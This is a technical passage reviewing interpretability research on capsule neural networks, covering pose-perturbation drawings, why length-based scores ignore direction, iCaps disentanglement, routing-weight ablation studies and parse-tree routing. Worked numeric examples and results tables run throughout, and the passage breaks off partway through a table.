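The decoder has about 1.4 million of the network's 8.2 million weights. Deleting it after training doesn't change any scores, because the classifier doesn't use its output, but its presence during training does affect what the classifier learns. With three rounds of routing, training with the decoder reduced the error on the 10,000 test digits from 0.35% to 0.25%, or about ten fewer mistakes. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, found a similar drop with routing, from 0.39% to 0.28%, but almost none without routing, from 0.34% to 0.33%. These improvements don't show that the trained classifier uses pose, since an extra training task can improve a network's features in many ways.

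### Changing one number and redrawing the digit

To see what each of the 16 numbers in the correct digit's capsule represents, Sabour and colleagues shifted one number at a time from −0.25 to 0.25 in steps of 0.05 and used the decoder to draw each of the eleven results. In one row of drawings the strokes get thicker, and in another the digit leans. One of the 16 numbers almost always changed the digit's width. Others changed one part of the digit. In a 6, for example, one number changed the size of the loop and another changed the length of the upper stroke. Some numbers changed two things together, such as scale and thickness.

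In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Zhu described these experiments as showing that different entries "controlled different features". This is true of the drawings, but it may not be true of the classification.

*Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) repeated the experiment on four datasets. On MNIST it again found numbers for thickness, height, width and skew, and others specific to one digit, such as the curl at the bottom left of some 2s. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, changing most of a capsule's numbers seemed to change the drawing's colour. Drawings were much worse on colour images and on datasets whose classes vary widely, possibly because the decoder had too few layers, the paper suggests. A blurred drawing therefore doesn't show that the capsule lacks the information, since the decoder may be unable to draw it. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020)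 obtained similar drawings from capsules without routing.

The decoder contributes part of what people see. Sabour and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that the network misclassified as a 3. The decoder drew a 5 from the 5-capsule and a 3 from the 3-capsule, although the input was the same. The decoder receives 160 numbers, 144 of them zero, and the position of the other 16 determines which digit it draws. Each digit therefore has its own decoder weights, so the fifth of the 16 numbers might set the width of a 2 and the slant of a 7.

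*DeepCaps* (2019) changed this by using one set of 32 pose numbers as the decoder inputs for every class, so that people could give each number a single label. The numbers that varied most across MNIST produced large, separate changes in the decoded image, such as rotation, elongation and thickness, while those that varied least produced small local changes, often mixed together.

Researchers still use the 2017 scheme. *Investigation on deep learning-based galaxy image translation models* (2025) trained a network with two 16-number capsules, one for spiral galaxies and one for ellipticals. The margin loss sets the capsules' lengths. The decoder receives the longer capsule, and the numbers in it determine the galaxy the decoder draws.

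### Why the score ignores direction

A digit's score is the length of its capsule:

score_j = |v_j| = √(v_1² + v_2² + … + v_16²)

If you rotate a capsule's 16-number vector without changing its length, the decoder draws the digit with a different shape, but the classification score stays the same. The drawings therefore show how the decoder uses the 16 numbers, while the classifier uses only the sum of their squares.

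If all 16 entries are 0.225, the sum of squares is 16 × 0.050625 = 0.81, so the length is 0.90. The table shows how several changes affect this length.

| Change to the capsule | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One entry goes up by 0.25, to 0.475 | 0.99 |
| One entry goes down by 0.25, to −0.025 | 0.87 |
| One entry switches sign, to −0.225 | 0.90 |
| One entry goes up to 0.475 and the other 15 shrink to 0.197 | 0.90 |

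The second and third rows correspond to the two ends of a row of drawings. At both ends, the digit's capsule is still much longer than the competing capsules, whose lengths are near 0.1. In the fourth row, changing an entry by 0.45, nearly twice the maximum change in the drawings in either direction, has no effect on the score.

When an entry with value v shifts by δ, the squared length changes by 2δv + δ², which depends on v and δ but not on which entry shifts. If the width entry and the thickness entry are both at 0.225, raising either one by 0.25 changes the score by the same amount, even though the resulting drawings differ. On a badly written digit, where two capsules are almost equally long, such a shift could change the answer, but it would do so by changing the vector's length, regardless of which feature the entry controls in the drawing.

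*Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* replaced an entry with values from −0.25 to 0.25 instead of adding these values to the entry. Because (−0.25)² = 0.25², the first and last drawings in each row come from vectors of the same length. The classifier would therefore give both vectors the same score, even though these two drawings should differ most.

Large shifts can also produce vectors that the network could never output. For example, if a capsule has length 0.90 and one entry is 0.5, raising that entry to 0.75 increases the length to 1.06, but squashing keeps every real capsule's length below 1. The decoder still produces an image, but it was never trained on an input like this.

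The same division appears in other capsule designs that score by length. *CapProNet* (2018) trained capsules of two numbers each on CIFAR-10, so their outputs can be plotted as points. Images of a capsule's own class lie further from the centre than other images do, which separates the classes. Images of the same class also spread out at different angles, which reflect variation within that class.

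### Pose is in the capsule, whether or not the score uses it

Two experiments suggest that digit capsules do encode pose. This is compatible with the length argument, which does not imply that the pose numbers are meaningless or that the variation in the decoded images comes from the decoder alone.

Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, trained a capsule network without a decoder, froze it, and then trained a decoder on its output. Changing single entries of that output still produced orderly changes in the decoder's images, so the capsules must have encoded pose before the decoder was added. A decoder trained this way is a kind of probe. It shows that the capsules encode pose, but not that the classifier uses it.

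Punjabi and colleagues objected that the 2017 drawings tested the decoder more than the capsules, and devised a test that doesn't use the decoder. They made copies of one digit at different sizes, angles and stroke widths, and recorded the capsule vector for each copy. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most, and altered the capsule vector along those directions. They then searched for an input image that would make the network produce the altered vector, using the same kind of pixel-by-pixel optimisation as feature visualisation, with a filter to keep the images smooth.

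The method reproduced changes of scale, vertical position and thickness with little distortion. Rotation worked less well, probably because few training digits were strongly rotated. When a 2 was rotated one way, only its tail turned, and when it was rotated the other way, only its top did. Moving along the first principal direction made digits lose their shape altogether, and Punjabi and colleagues suggested that this direction might mainly follow the vector's length and therefore the class. They concluded that capsules encode instantiation parameters and that this can help classification. Their experiment supports the first conclusion but doesn't test the second, because they changed the vector and looked for matching images without checking whether the scores depended on the change.

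*EquiCaps* (2025) also tested pose encoding without a decoder. Given a picture of an object, it retrieved the three pictures with the most similar internal values. These consistently showed objects in similar poses, whereas a method trained to ignore differences in pose returned a wide range of poses. The pose values also changed predictably when the researchers transformed the input.

### Poses in the lower capsules

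A defender of capsules can reply that the length argument applies only to the last layer. Each primary capsule's pose goes into its votes, and the length of a digit capsule depends on how well those votes agree. Suppose a digit capsule receives just two votes, each of length 1.5 after routing has weighted them:

- If they point the same way, the sum has length 3 and the score is 0.90.
- If they are at right angles, the sum has length 2.12 and the score is 0.82.
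- If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the score is 0.

Turning one vote without changing its length can therefore lower the score from 0.90 to 0. Routing also computes its weights from the directions of the votes, so the lower poses can affect the score through those weights too. The reply is correct, and the network as a whole can use pose even though its last step discards it.

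Some results fit this account. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on MNIST digits placed at random positions, then tested both on digits with small rotations, stretches and slants that neither had trained on. Both reached 99.2% accuracy on the untransformed digits. On the transformed digits, the capsule network reached 79% and the convolutional network 66%. But the two networks differ in much more than their use of pose, so the comparison cannot show where the advantage comes from.

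The drawings also don't show which lower pose numbers matter. The decoder receives only digit capsules, so there are no drawings for the eight numbers in a primary capsule. The learned grid W_ij could give one of those numbers a weight near zero for every digit, and the score would then barely depend on it. Calling the numbers a "pose" may also be misleading. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning with Capsules* that training a capsule network doesn't force its learned poses to take an interpretable geometric form.

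Smith (2020), in *Are capsules a good idea?*, points out that a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so four orientations describe it equally well. A part capsule has to output one of them, and the prediction it sends upwards depends on this arbitrary choice. Smith also built a capsule model that draws digits by placing small templates in different poses. When digits differed greatly in rotation, the model used different templates for corresponding strokes, although it was designed to rotate the same ones. The drawings were still accurate, so a good redrawing does not show that a capsule model has found the right parts or poses.

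Smith's model also shows that access to top-level poses can help a classifier. Smith trained the model on upright digits, then tested classifiers on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees. A classifier that received only the presence of each top-level object was right 78% of the time, and one that also received the poses was right 90% of the time. The 2017 network can't benefit in this way because its final decision uses only length.

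Capsules that store presence and pose separately have a similar limit. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) criticized the earlier design for using length to represent presence, mainly because this requires a squashing function they called unprincipled. Their new capsules have one number for presence and a four-by-four matrix for pose. The pose is the weighted average of the incoming votes, and presence depends on how tightly the votes cluster around it. For some pose entry, votes of 2, 3 and 4 average 3, and votes of 12, 13 and 14 average 13, but both sets are equally tight. Shifting every vote for a class by the same amount therefore changes the class's pose without changing its score.

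### Separating class from style in iCaps

A digit capsule in the 2017 network contains both what makes a digit a 7 and how its writer drew it. In *iCaps*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two so that people could explain a prediction from the class-relevant numbers alone. They started from DeepCaps. The capsule classifier outputs a short vector c for the class-relevant features, a second network outputs a vector r for everything else, and an image generator redraws the picture from both. For digits, c has four numbers and r has eight. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into male and female, c has eight and r has sixteen.

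Training uses pairs of images from different classes and swaps their r vectors. Besides the margin loss and the usual penalty for inaccurate redrawings, it imposes several requirements:

- A separate classifier must assign a swapped picture to the class that c came from, and its scores must not depend on which r the picture uses.
- Encoding the swapped picture again must recover the same r.
- The average value of every number in c must differ between classes.
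- When two redrawings differ in only one number of c, another network must be able to tell which number it was. This discourages two numbers from drawing the same change.

Jung and colleagues first tested accuracy. They also trained a new classifier on r alone, which should do no better than guessing if r contains nothing about the class.

| Classifier | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 94.5% | 97.7% |
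| DeepCaps | 99.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| iCaps | 99.2% | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| New classifier given only r | 9.9% | 9.9% | 50.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The paper describes the accuracy as undiminished, which is fair for MNIST and CelebA. But on SVHN the error rate is 8.0%, compared with 2.9% for DeepCaps. The separation worked well by the paper's own measure, whereas with an earlier method, a classifier trained on the leftover features could still identify the CelebA class 78.6% of the time.

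The generated pictures also looked as intended. On MNIST, swapping showed that r carried thickness and skew, the properties that the 2017 drawings had made famous. The four numbers in c instead corresponded to a large circle, a straight line, a small circle in the lower part, and a line in the upper part. On CelebA, Jung and colleagues looked at test photographs with high and low values of each of the eight numbers and named them accordingly: age, hair length, makeup, skin tone, men's bangs, clothes, beard and smiling. Some of these reflect which photographs are in the collection more than differences between the sexes. For example, the smiling faces included about twice as many women as men.

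Jung and colleagues report in *Supplementary material for iCaps* that, of the design choices they varied, the swapped-picture classifier mattered most. Adding it raised the mutual information between c and the CelebA label, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, from 0.08 to 0.56. With half as many numbers in c, several concepts could share a single number on the digit datasets, and with twice as many, people found it hard to say what each one represented. Over three runs with the same settings, most concepts reappeared but some were unclear.

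The supplement also shows how a generator's images can mislead viewers. Some of the photographs with the most extreme "beard" values showed people without beards, but the same people appeared to have beards in the redrawn versions. Jung and colleagues explain that training separates concepts in the redrawn image, not in the real one.

None of these tests changes a number in c and measures the effect on the capsule's score. But anyone can calculate the effect, because the score is still a length. Jung and colleagues print the eight values and the confidence for four faces, and each time the confidence matches the length of the eight values to about 0.001. The table shows the first face, which the network classified as female with a confidence of 0.999. The last column gives each value's share of the squared length.

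| Concept | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | −0.523 | 27.5% |
| Skin tone | −0.469 | 22.1% |
| Beard | 0.408 | 16.7% |
| Makeup | −0.364 | 13.3% |
| Men's bangs | 0.306 | 9.4% |
| Hair length | −0.271 | 7.4% |
| Clothes | 0.175 | 3.1% |
| Age | −0.073 | 0.5% |

They explain this prediction by the long hair, pale skin and smile, and by the absence of a beard and men's bangs. On the beard scale, positive values mean no beard and negative values mean a beard, so changing 0.408 to −0.408 changes the description from "no beard" to "beard". The square is the same, so the score for "female" doesn't change. The other confident face in their example is a man's, and all eight of his values have the opposite sign to hers. Reversing all eight of her signs would give the generator the same pattern of signs as his, but her capsule would still score "female" just as highly.

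So the signs encode the difference between these two faces, but the score depends only on the size of each value, which doesn't distinguish a beard from its absence. Adding a beard to the photograph might still lower the score, because it would change the lower capsules and their votes. Testing this requires changing the photograph or those capsules, not just the sign in c.

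## Removing capsules to see which ones the classification needs

The poses of lower capsules can affect a capsule network's score through their votes, but drawings made from the top capsule can't show which poses do. Two studies from the University of Antwerp used ablation to test which lower capsules the classification needs. They ranked the lower capsules by routing weight, removed the low-ranked ones, and counted how many images the network still classified correctly. One study used matrix capsules, the 2018 design by Hinton and colleagues, and the other used both that design and the 2017 capsule network.

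### Routing by clustering

In a matrix capsule, the number for presence, or activation, lies between 0 and 1. Capsule i votes for the pose of capsule j in the next layer by multiplying its own four-by-four pose matrix M_i by a learned matrix W_ij of the same size:

V_ij = M_i W_ij

The idea is that a change of viewpoint has a complicated effect on pixels but a simple one on pose matrices. If W_ij represents how a nose is positioned in a face, turning the head changes the nose's pose and its vote together, and the votes of the nose and the mouth still agree.

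Routing treats the votes as points and looks for clusters, using a standard method called expectation-maximization, or EM. At first, each lower capsule divides its weight equally among the higher ones. Two steps then alternate:

- Each higher capsule computes the weighted average of its votes and their spread, separately for each of the 16 pose entries. The average becomes its pose, and a smaller spread gives it a higher activation.
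- Each lower capsule divides its weight again, in proportion to a_j p_ij. Here a_j is the activation of higher capsule j, and p_ij is the height, at i's vote, of a bell curve with j's average and spread.

The activation is

a_j = logistic(λ(β_a − Σ_h (β_u + log σ_h) Σ_i R_ij))

where σ_h is the spread of the votes on pose entry h, and R_ij is the routing weight multiplied by the lower capsule's activation. β_a and β_u are learned, λ rises from round to round on a fixed schedule, and the logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

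Suppose three fully active lower capsules vote on a single pose entry of two higher capsules, A and B, with λ = β_a = 1 and β_u = 0. With equal weights, the votes for A have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, and those for B have a mean of 4 and a variance of 6. The resulting activations are 0.62 for A and 0.41 for B. The last column shows the share of each lower capsule's weight that then goes to A.

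| Lower capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B | Weight to A at first | Weight to A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The first two capsules agree about A, so most of their weight moves to A. The third capsule's vote for B falls exactly on B's average, but B's bell curve is wide and low, so that capsule's weight stays almost evenly split. In the next round, A's average moves from 3 to 2.7, closer to the two votes that agree.

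### Pose entries and activations on MNIST

*Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks* (Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) trained a matrix capsule network on handwritten digits. The network has an ordinary convolutional layer, followed by a layer of primary capsules, two convolutional capsule layers and ten class capsules, with two rounds of routing between layers. It classified 97% of the test digits correctly when trained with a decoder and 98% without one.

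Hinton and colleagues had reported an error of 0.44% on the same digits, and the code may explain some of the gap. *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"* (Gritzman, 2019) compared several open-source versions on smallNORB, a collection of photographs of toys. The version that Bondarenko and colleagues later built on reached 89.5% accuracy with two rounds of routing, while Gritzman lists the original at 97.8%. Gritzman found that in open-source versions, higher capsules at different image positions often don't compete for the same lower capsule, though they should. A network with this mistake would have different routing weights from the published design.

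To see what the pose entries encode, Bondarenko and colleagues took one image of each digit, shifted single entries of the class capsule's pose up or down by as much as 0.3, and had the decoder redraw the digit. Some entries changed several properties of the whole digit, while others changed one stroke, such as the curve of a 7's top line, the length of a 5's bottom curve, or how far a 4 was open at the top. These properties are hardly poses in the everyday sense, and the researchers preferred the older term "instantiation parameters". They suspect that what the entries encode depends heavily on the dataset.

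These drawings are even less related to the score than the 2017 network's, because the classifier compares only activations, and changing a class capsule's pose does not change its activation.

They also checked whether some capsules in the middle of the network are active mainly for one digit. For each kind of capsule, they recorded the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of its activation on each digit. In the last layer, the correct digit's capsule always had the highest average. One layer earlier, the activations fell in a much narrower range, roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and the averages looked similar for all ten digits.

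Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that activations alone are a poor basis for explaining predictions. The middle layers could still contain plenty of information about the digit, because the study's averages group each kind of capsule across positions and leave out where a feature is and what pose it has. For example, a capsule for vertical strokes could be active somewhere in a 1, a 4 and a 9, and the stroke's position and pose would then distinguish the digits.

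### Ranking capsules by where their votes go

Bondarenko and colleagues next ranked the capsules by importance. They ran the training images through the network, averaged the final routing weight of every connection, and calculated how much each lower capsule's averages varied across the capsules above it. A capsule that gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the ten digits has a variance of 0 and ranks last. One that gives 0.55 to the 7 and 0.05 to each of the others has a variance of 0.0225 and ranks higher. They reasoned that a capsule with evenly spread weights favors no digit and so contributes little.

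They then masked the lowest-ranked inputs to three layers: 14% of the inputs to the first convolutional capsule layer, 42% of those to the second, and 58% of those to the class capsules. They had chosen the cut-off for each layer separately, to remove as many capsules as possible with little loss of accuracy.

| Layers with masked inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Any one layer | 96–97% |
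| The first and either of the others | 96% |
| The last two | 92% |
| All three | 91% |

The network lost six points, but it kept about 80% of its capsules, because the layer with by far the most capsules lost only 14% of them. The results for the last two layers are more informative. Masking either one lowered the score by at most about a point, but masking both lowered it by five. Capsules in one layer may compensate for losses in the other, like the two features in max(a, b), or the second mask may do more damage because the first has already made the network's values unusual.

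The ranking is flawed because routing weights change from image to image, and Bondarenko and colleagues average them before measuring how much they vary across digits. Consider a capsule that always sends its whole vote to the correct digit. Over equal numbers of all ten digits, its average weight to each is 0.1, so it ranks last even though it is as useful as a capsule can be. Calculating the variance for each image and then averaging would avoid this. The weights also describe only how a capsule divides its vote, not how active it is, so a nearly inactive capsule can rank high.

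Routing weights may not indicate importance at all. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five routing algorithms and found that they often did worse than equal or random weights. In most cases, routing pushed the weights towards extremes without changing the classification. If the classification is the same with equal weights, a high weight is poor evidence that a capsule mattered.

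EM routing did better than that on smallNORB. Hinton and colleagues reported an error of 9.7% with one round, when the output comes from equal weights. The error fell to 1.8% with three rounds but rose to 3.9% with five. Gritzman's version also improved, from 86.2% accuracy with one round to 95.4% with two. So routing weights can affect a network's accuracy, but these results don't show that the weights rank its capsules correctly.

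Researchers still explain capsule networks through routing. In *Interpreting Capsule Networks for Image Classification by Routing Path Visualization*, Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues (2026) draw how much of each image region the network routes to each capsule. The pictures can show where the predicted object is, even though the network was trained only on class labels. The researchers propose using the pictures to interpret what a capsule detects and to "speculate how the network makes a prediction", which fairly describes what pictures of routing allow.

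### Pose numbers that change two things at once

*Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023, revised December 2024) begins with the pose drawings. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen the size of the change by convention, usually 0.25 in either direction. Tawalbeh and Oramas instead measured which values each digit's capsule takes. In the 2017 network, the values ranged from −0.55 to 0.50 for a handwritten 5, but only from −0.20 to 0.30 for a 2. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the widest range was −0.6 to 0.6.

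They then replaced one pose number at a time with 12 values spread across the widest range measured for the dataset. In two newer and deeper capsule networks, these values rotated the drawings of the 1 and the 6 and deformed the 9, while values from the conventional range barely changed the drawings.

A range pooled over all digits can still include values that some digits never take. For example, no image of a 2 in the data has a pose number of −0.55. A value that far from zero can also make a capsule longer than squashing allows. Tawalbeh and Oramas therefore repeated the drawings with a separate range for each digit. This keeps each number within the range for its digit, but the capsule can still be too long, because 16 numbers that are each normal can form a combination that never occurs.

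In both versions, changing a single pose number often altered more than one property. For the digits 1 to 4, changing one number altered both rotation and thickness. The same number could also control different properties in different digits, as expected from the 2017 decoder. Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that capsule networks may be interpretable but their representations are not disentangled, meaning that properties don't each have their own number.

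The mathematics of the 2017 design helps explain the mixing. Suppose one pose number stores width w and another stores slant s. Replacing them with (w + s)/√2 and (s − w)/√2 rotates the vector by 45 degrees without changing its length. If the learned vote matrices rotate every vote for that digit in the same way, the votes agree exactly as much as before, and the first layer of the decoder can undo the rotation before drawing. Each of the two numbers now changes both width and slant, but the scores, redrawn images and training loss are the same, so the loss doesn't favour the readable version. EM routing does treat the two versions differently, because it measures the spread of each pose entry separately, but Tawalbeh and Oramas saw similar mixing in their matrix capsule network.

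They also measured accuracy after changing the pose numbers. They had the decoder redraw the digit from the altered capsule, then gave the drawing to the network as a new image, rather than scoring the altered capsule itself. Accuracy stayed fairly high for the 2017 network, but for the matrix capsule network it fell gradually as the pose values approached the top of their range. The network could have failed to recognize the drawings because the decoder drew them badly, so the fall doesn't establish that the classifier uses the pose.

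### Accuracy with only the top-ranked units

The ablation experiments change the classifier's own computation. Tawalbeh and Oramas ranked the filters in the convolutional layer by average activation and the primary capsules by routing weight, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to zero. For MNIST and SVHN, they kept 35 filters and ten primary capsules.

They ranked the capsules in two ways. The "forward path" keeps capsules with a high routing weight to any class. The "backward path" uses only the weights leading to the class the network predicted. The table shows accuracy on test images, with CelebA again sorted into male and female.

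| Network and units kept | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, all | 99.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| Forward path | 95.1% | 88.3% | 86.2% | 99.7% |
| Backward path | 78.5% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 99.9% |
| Matrix capsules, all | 98.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 72.2% |
| Forward path | 97.8% | 78.9% | 85.2% | 65.0% |
| Backward path | 97.6% | 78.7% | 85.1% | 71.2% |

Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that the network needs only a small number of its units. The matrix capsule results mostly support this, but the 2017 network gets worse by more than its accuracies suggest. Its error on MNIST rises from 0.9% to 4.9% with the forward path and to 21.5% with the backward path.

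The backward path does worse there even though it selects the capsules most closely tied to the predicted digit. This may be because the capsules that send most of their vote to a digit aren't the ones that distinguish it from similar digits. For example, a vertical stroke can support both a 1 and a 7, and the network may need a weaker vote from another capsule to decide between them.

Some of their results do suggest that the ranking follows the shapes of the digits. In the 2017 network, the top-ten lists for 1 and 7 shared four capsules, and those for 3 and 5 shared three. When the decoder redrew digits using only the selected units, the handwritten ones were missing strokes but still recognizable. On house numbers, parts of neighbouring digits tended to disappear from the drawing, so the selected units may respond mainly to the digit in the middle.

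### Sufficiency, zeros and the missing control

Keeping the top units and removing the rest tests whether the top units are sufficient for the classification. It does not show that the full network depends on them, since other units might do the same job. Testing necessity requires removing the top units and keeping the rest, as Bau and colleagues did with the 20 units for ski resorts. Neither Antwerp study reports such a test.

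Setting capsules to zero also changes the network in ways unrelated to what they detect. In the 2017 network, removing most of a digit's votes shortens their sum. Cutting the sum from length 3 to length 1 lowers the digit's score from 0.9 to 0.5. If all ten sums shrink in proportion, the same digit still wins, but with a score that training would have penalized.

In a matrix capsule network, removing capsules reduces the total weight Σ_i R_ij, which multiplies the evidence in the activation formula. Gritzman points out that when this total is too small, all activations stay near one fixed value regardless of the votes. Suppose that value is 0.5, and that each unit of weight adds 0.04 to the input of one capsule's logistic function and subtracts 0.04 from another's. With a total weight of 100, the two capsules' activations are 0.98 and 0.02. Removing 58% of the weight changes them to 0.84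 and 0.16, even if the remaining votes agree just as well. When this happens in a middle layer, the next layer receives activations unlike those it trained on. This could account for part of the five-point loss when Bondarenko and colleagues masked two successive layers.

The most serious omission in both studies is a comparison with randomly chosen units. Accuracy of 91% after masking low-ranked capsules would be good evidence for the ranking if masking the same number of random capsules gave 60%, but not if it gave 90%. The CIFAR-10 experiment on ordinary filters included this control, and zeroing random filters did far less damage than zeroing chosen ones. Adding it to the capsule studies would take very little extra work, since it uses the same trained network. It would need several random draws per layer, each with the same number of capsules as the ranked set, because a single draw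 might include or miss an important capsule by chance.

The studies show that capsule networks can lose many units and still classify most images correctly, but not that routing weights identify the units the classification needs. *A taxonomy of interpretation and explanation methods for capsule network architectures*, a 2026 review, finds that researchers have studied what capsules encode more than why a capsule network makes a particular prediction.

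### The rise on CIFAR-10

In the table, removing most of the 2017 network's units raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.3% to 99.7% or 99.9%, which makes little sense as an effect of pruning. For comparison, Hinton and colleagues reached 88.1% with a full matrix capsule network. Tawalbeh and Oramas note the rise but don't explain it, and their own matrix capsule network lost accuracy on the same dataset when pruned.

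One possible explanation for the rise in accuracy is that the choice of units depended on the images' true labels. Tawalbeh and Oramas select top units for each class in some of their experiments. If an experimenter keeps only the "cat" units whenever an image's true label is "cat", the network may predict "cat" whatever the image shows, and every cat image will count as correct. Choosing units by the predicted class would be less likely to raise accuracy, because the full network's prediction was wrong for 15.7% of the images, and units chosen to support a wrong prediction should rarely correct it.

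This explanation is speculative. Tawalbeh and Oramas describe the forward path as ignoring the classes, and a similar procedure lowered accuracy on the other three datasets. A simple check would be to apply the units chosen for cats to photographs of all ten classes and count how many dogs and lorries the network classifies as cats. Until someone explains the rise, the CIFAR-10 figures are not evidence that the selected units are sufficient, and they give some reason to doubt the other accuracies from the same procedure.

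### Do the parts lie inside the whole?

Capsule networks are supposed to build wholes from parts, so Tawalbeh and Oramas also tested whether the image regions that primary capsules respond to lie inside the regions that matter to the class capsule. They passed on the output of one primary capsule at a time and calculated how sensitive the resulting prediction was to each pixel. This gave them a heatmap for the primary capsule, the supposed part, and another for the class capsule, the supposed whole.

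Tawalbeh and Oramas turned the class heatmap into a region by keeping the pixels above a threshold. The overlap score, called relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the part's heat that falls inside this region. If a part's heatmap adds up to 50 and 6 of that lies inside, the score is 12%. The table gives average scores for the 2017 network, using the 200 top-ranked primary capsules. For the last column, they first merged the 200 heatmaps into one by taking the highest value at each pixel.

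| Dataset | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Merged, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| SVHN | 60% | 26% | 6% | 25% |
| CelebA | 44% | 18% | 4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 33% | 5% | 24% |

For matrix capsules at a threshold of 0.25, the scores for single capsules were between 8% and 19%. Tawalbeh and Oramas take these low scores as a sign that capsule networks may not encode relations between parts and wholes as well as people usually assume. They caution that both heatmaps are sparse, often just scattered pixels, and that scores of this kind favour smooth, continuous heatmaps. Two sparse heatmaps of the same stroke could have almost no overlap.

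The scores are also hard to judge without a baseline. If a part's heat is spread evenly over the image, its score equals the share of the image that the region covers. A score of 12% is therefore more than twice chance if the region covers 5% of the image, but below chance if it covers 20%. Raising the threshold shrinks the region, which is why the CIFAR-10 score falls from 73% to 5% without any change to the network.

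Another problem is that the score can fall even when the merged heatmap covers much more of the object, as one would hope if different capsules detect different parts. This happened on CIFAR-10 and CelebA because the merged heatmap also extended beyond the small region kept from the class heatmap. Two capsules that respond to exactly the same pixels would score 100%, even though neither detects a part of what the other detects.

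A fairer test needs images whose parts are known in advance. Levi and van der Wilk (2025) built SynDaCaTE, a synthetic dataset for testing capsule networks, because it is difficult to tell whether a network trained only on class labels has learned parts and wholes.

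## Whether capsule routing builds a tree of parts and wholes

In the Antwerp study, heatmaps of parts and wholes barely overlapped, but comparing heatmaps is an indirect test. If a capsule network records which part belongs to which whole, it should do so in its routing weights, which researchers can read directly.

Sabour and colleagues call the intended structure a parse tree, after the diagrams linguists use to split a sentence into phrases and words. In a parse tree of a face, the face is at the top, with the eyes and mouth below it. Every active capsule is a node. Routing gives each one a parent in the layer above, so the large routing weights form the branches. Because routing weights change from image to image, each image should get its own tree. A person could then trace a prediction from "face" down to the parts that supported it.

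For routing to build a tree of parts and wholes, a capsule must send most of its output to a single parent on each image. It must also be able to change parents between images, because a vertical stroke can belong to a 1 in one picture and a 4 in another. The 2017 network routes between only two layers, so its trees have a single level of branches. On a picture of one digit, all the branches should lead to the same digit capsule.

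### Three rounds of routing

Suppose two lower capsules, 1 and 2, each vote for two higher capsules, A and B. Each vote has two numbers. The votes for A agree, and the votes for B point in opposite directions.

| | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Capsule 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Routing keeps a running score b_ij for each pair of lower capsule i and higher capsule j, starting at 0. Each round has four steps:

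1. Turn the scores into routing weights: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).
2. Add up the weighted votes for each higher capsule.
3. Squash each sum to a length below 1, which gives the output v_j.
4. Multiply each vote by v_j, entry by entry, add the products, and add the result to b_ij.

In the first round, every weight is 0.5. The sum for A is (2, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.8, 0). The sum for B is (0, 0.5), which it shortens to (0, 0.2). Each vote for A then scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Capsule 1's vote for B scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and capsule 2's scores −0.2. In the second round, capsule 1 therefore gives A a weight of exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.4)) = 0.77.

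| Round | Weight from 1 to A | Weight from 2 to A | Length of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

After three rounds, A is clearly the parent of both capsules. On an image where the votes for B agreed and the votes for A did not, the same steps would make B the parent.

A is already the longer capsule in the first round, when all the weights are equal, so in this example routing only increases the difference in length. Each lower capsule's weights must also add up to 1, even if the capsule has detected only background. Sabour and colleagues found that adding a "none of the above" option helped on CIFAR-10.

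### How often capsules change parents

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for parse trees in 121 capsule architectures, 81 for digits and 40 for CIFAR-10, with between one and eight routing layers. They measured the diversity of a capsule's routing as

diversity = (1/n) Σ_j std(c_j) / √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

Here n is the number of living capsules in the next layer, and std(c_j) is the standard deviation, across images, of the capsule's weight to capsule j. The square root is the standard deviation for an ideal capsule that puts all its weight on one parent for each image and uses all n parents equally often. Diversity is 1 for this ideal capsule and 0 for a capsule with the same weights on every image.

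Mitterreiter and colleagues multiply this by n and call the result the expected number of targets. It isn't a literal count, since a capsule with one permanent parent scores 0 and one that alternates evenly between two of seven parents scores 2.86.

The table gives averages for ten trained copies of one digit network, which has four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten. A capsule counts as dead if its length stays near zero on all images.

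| Capsule layer | Expected targets | Share of capsules active per image | Dead capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 100% | 0% |
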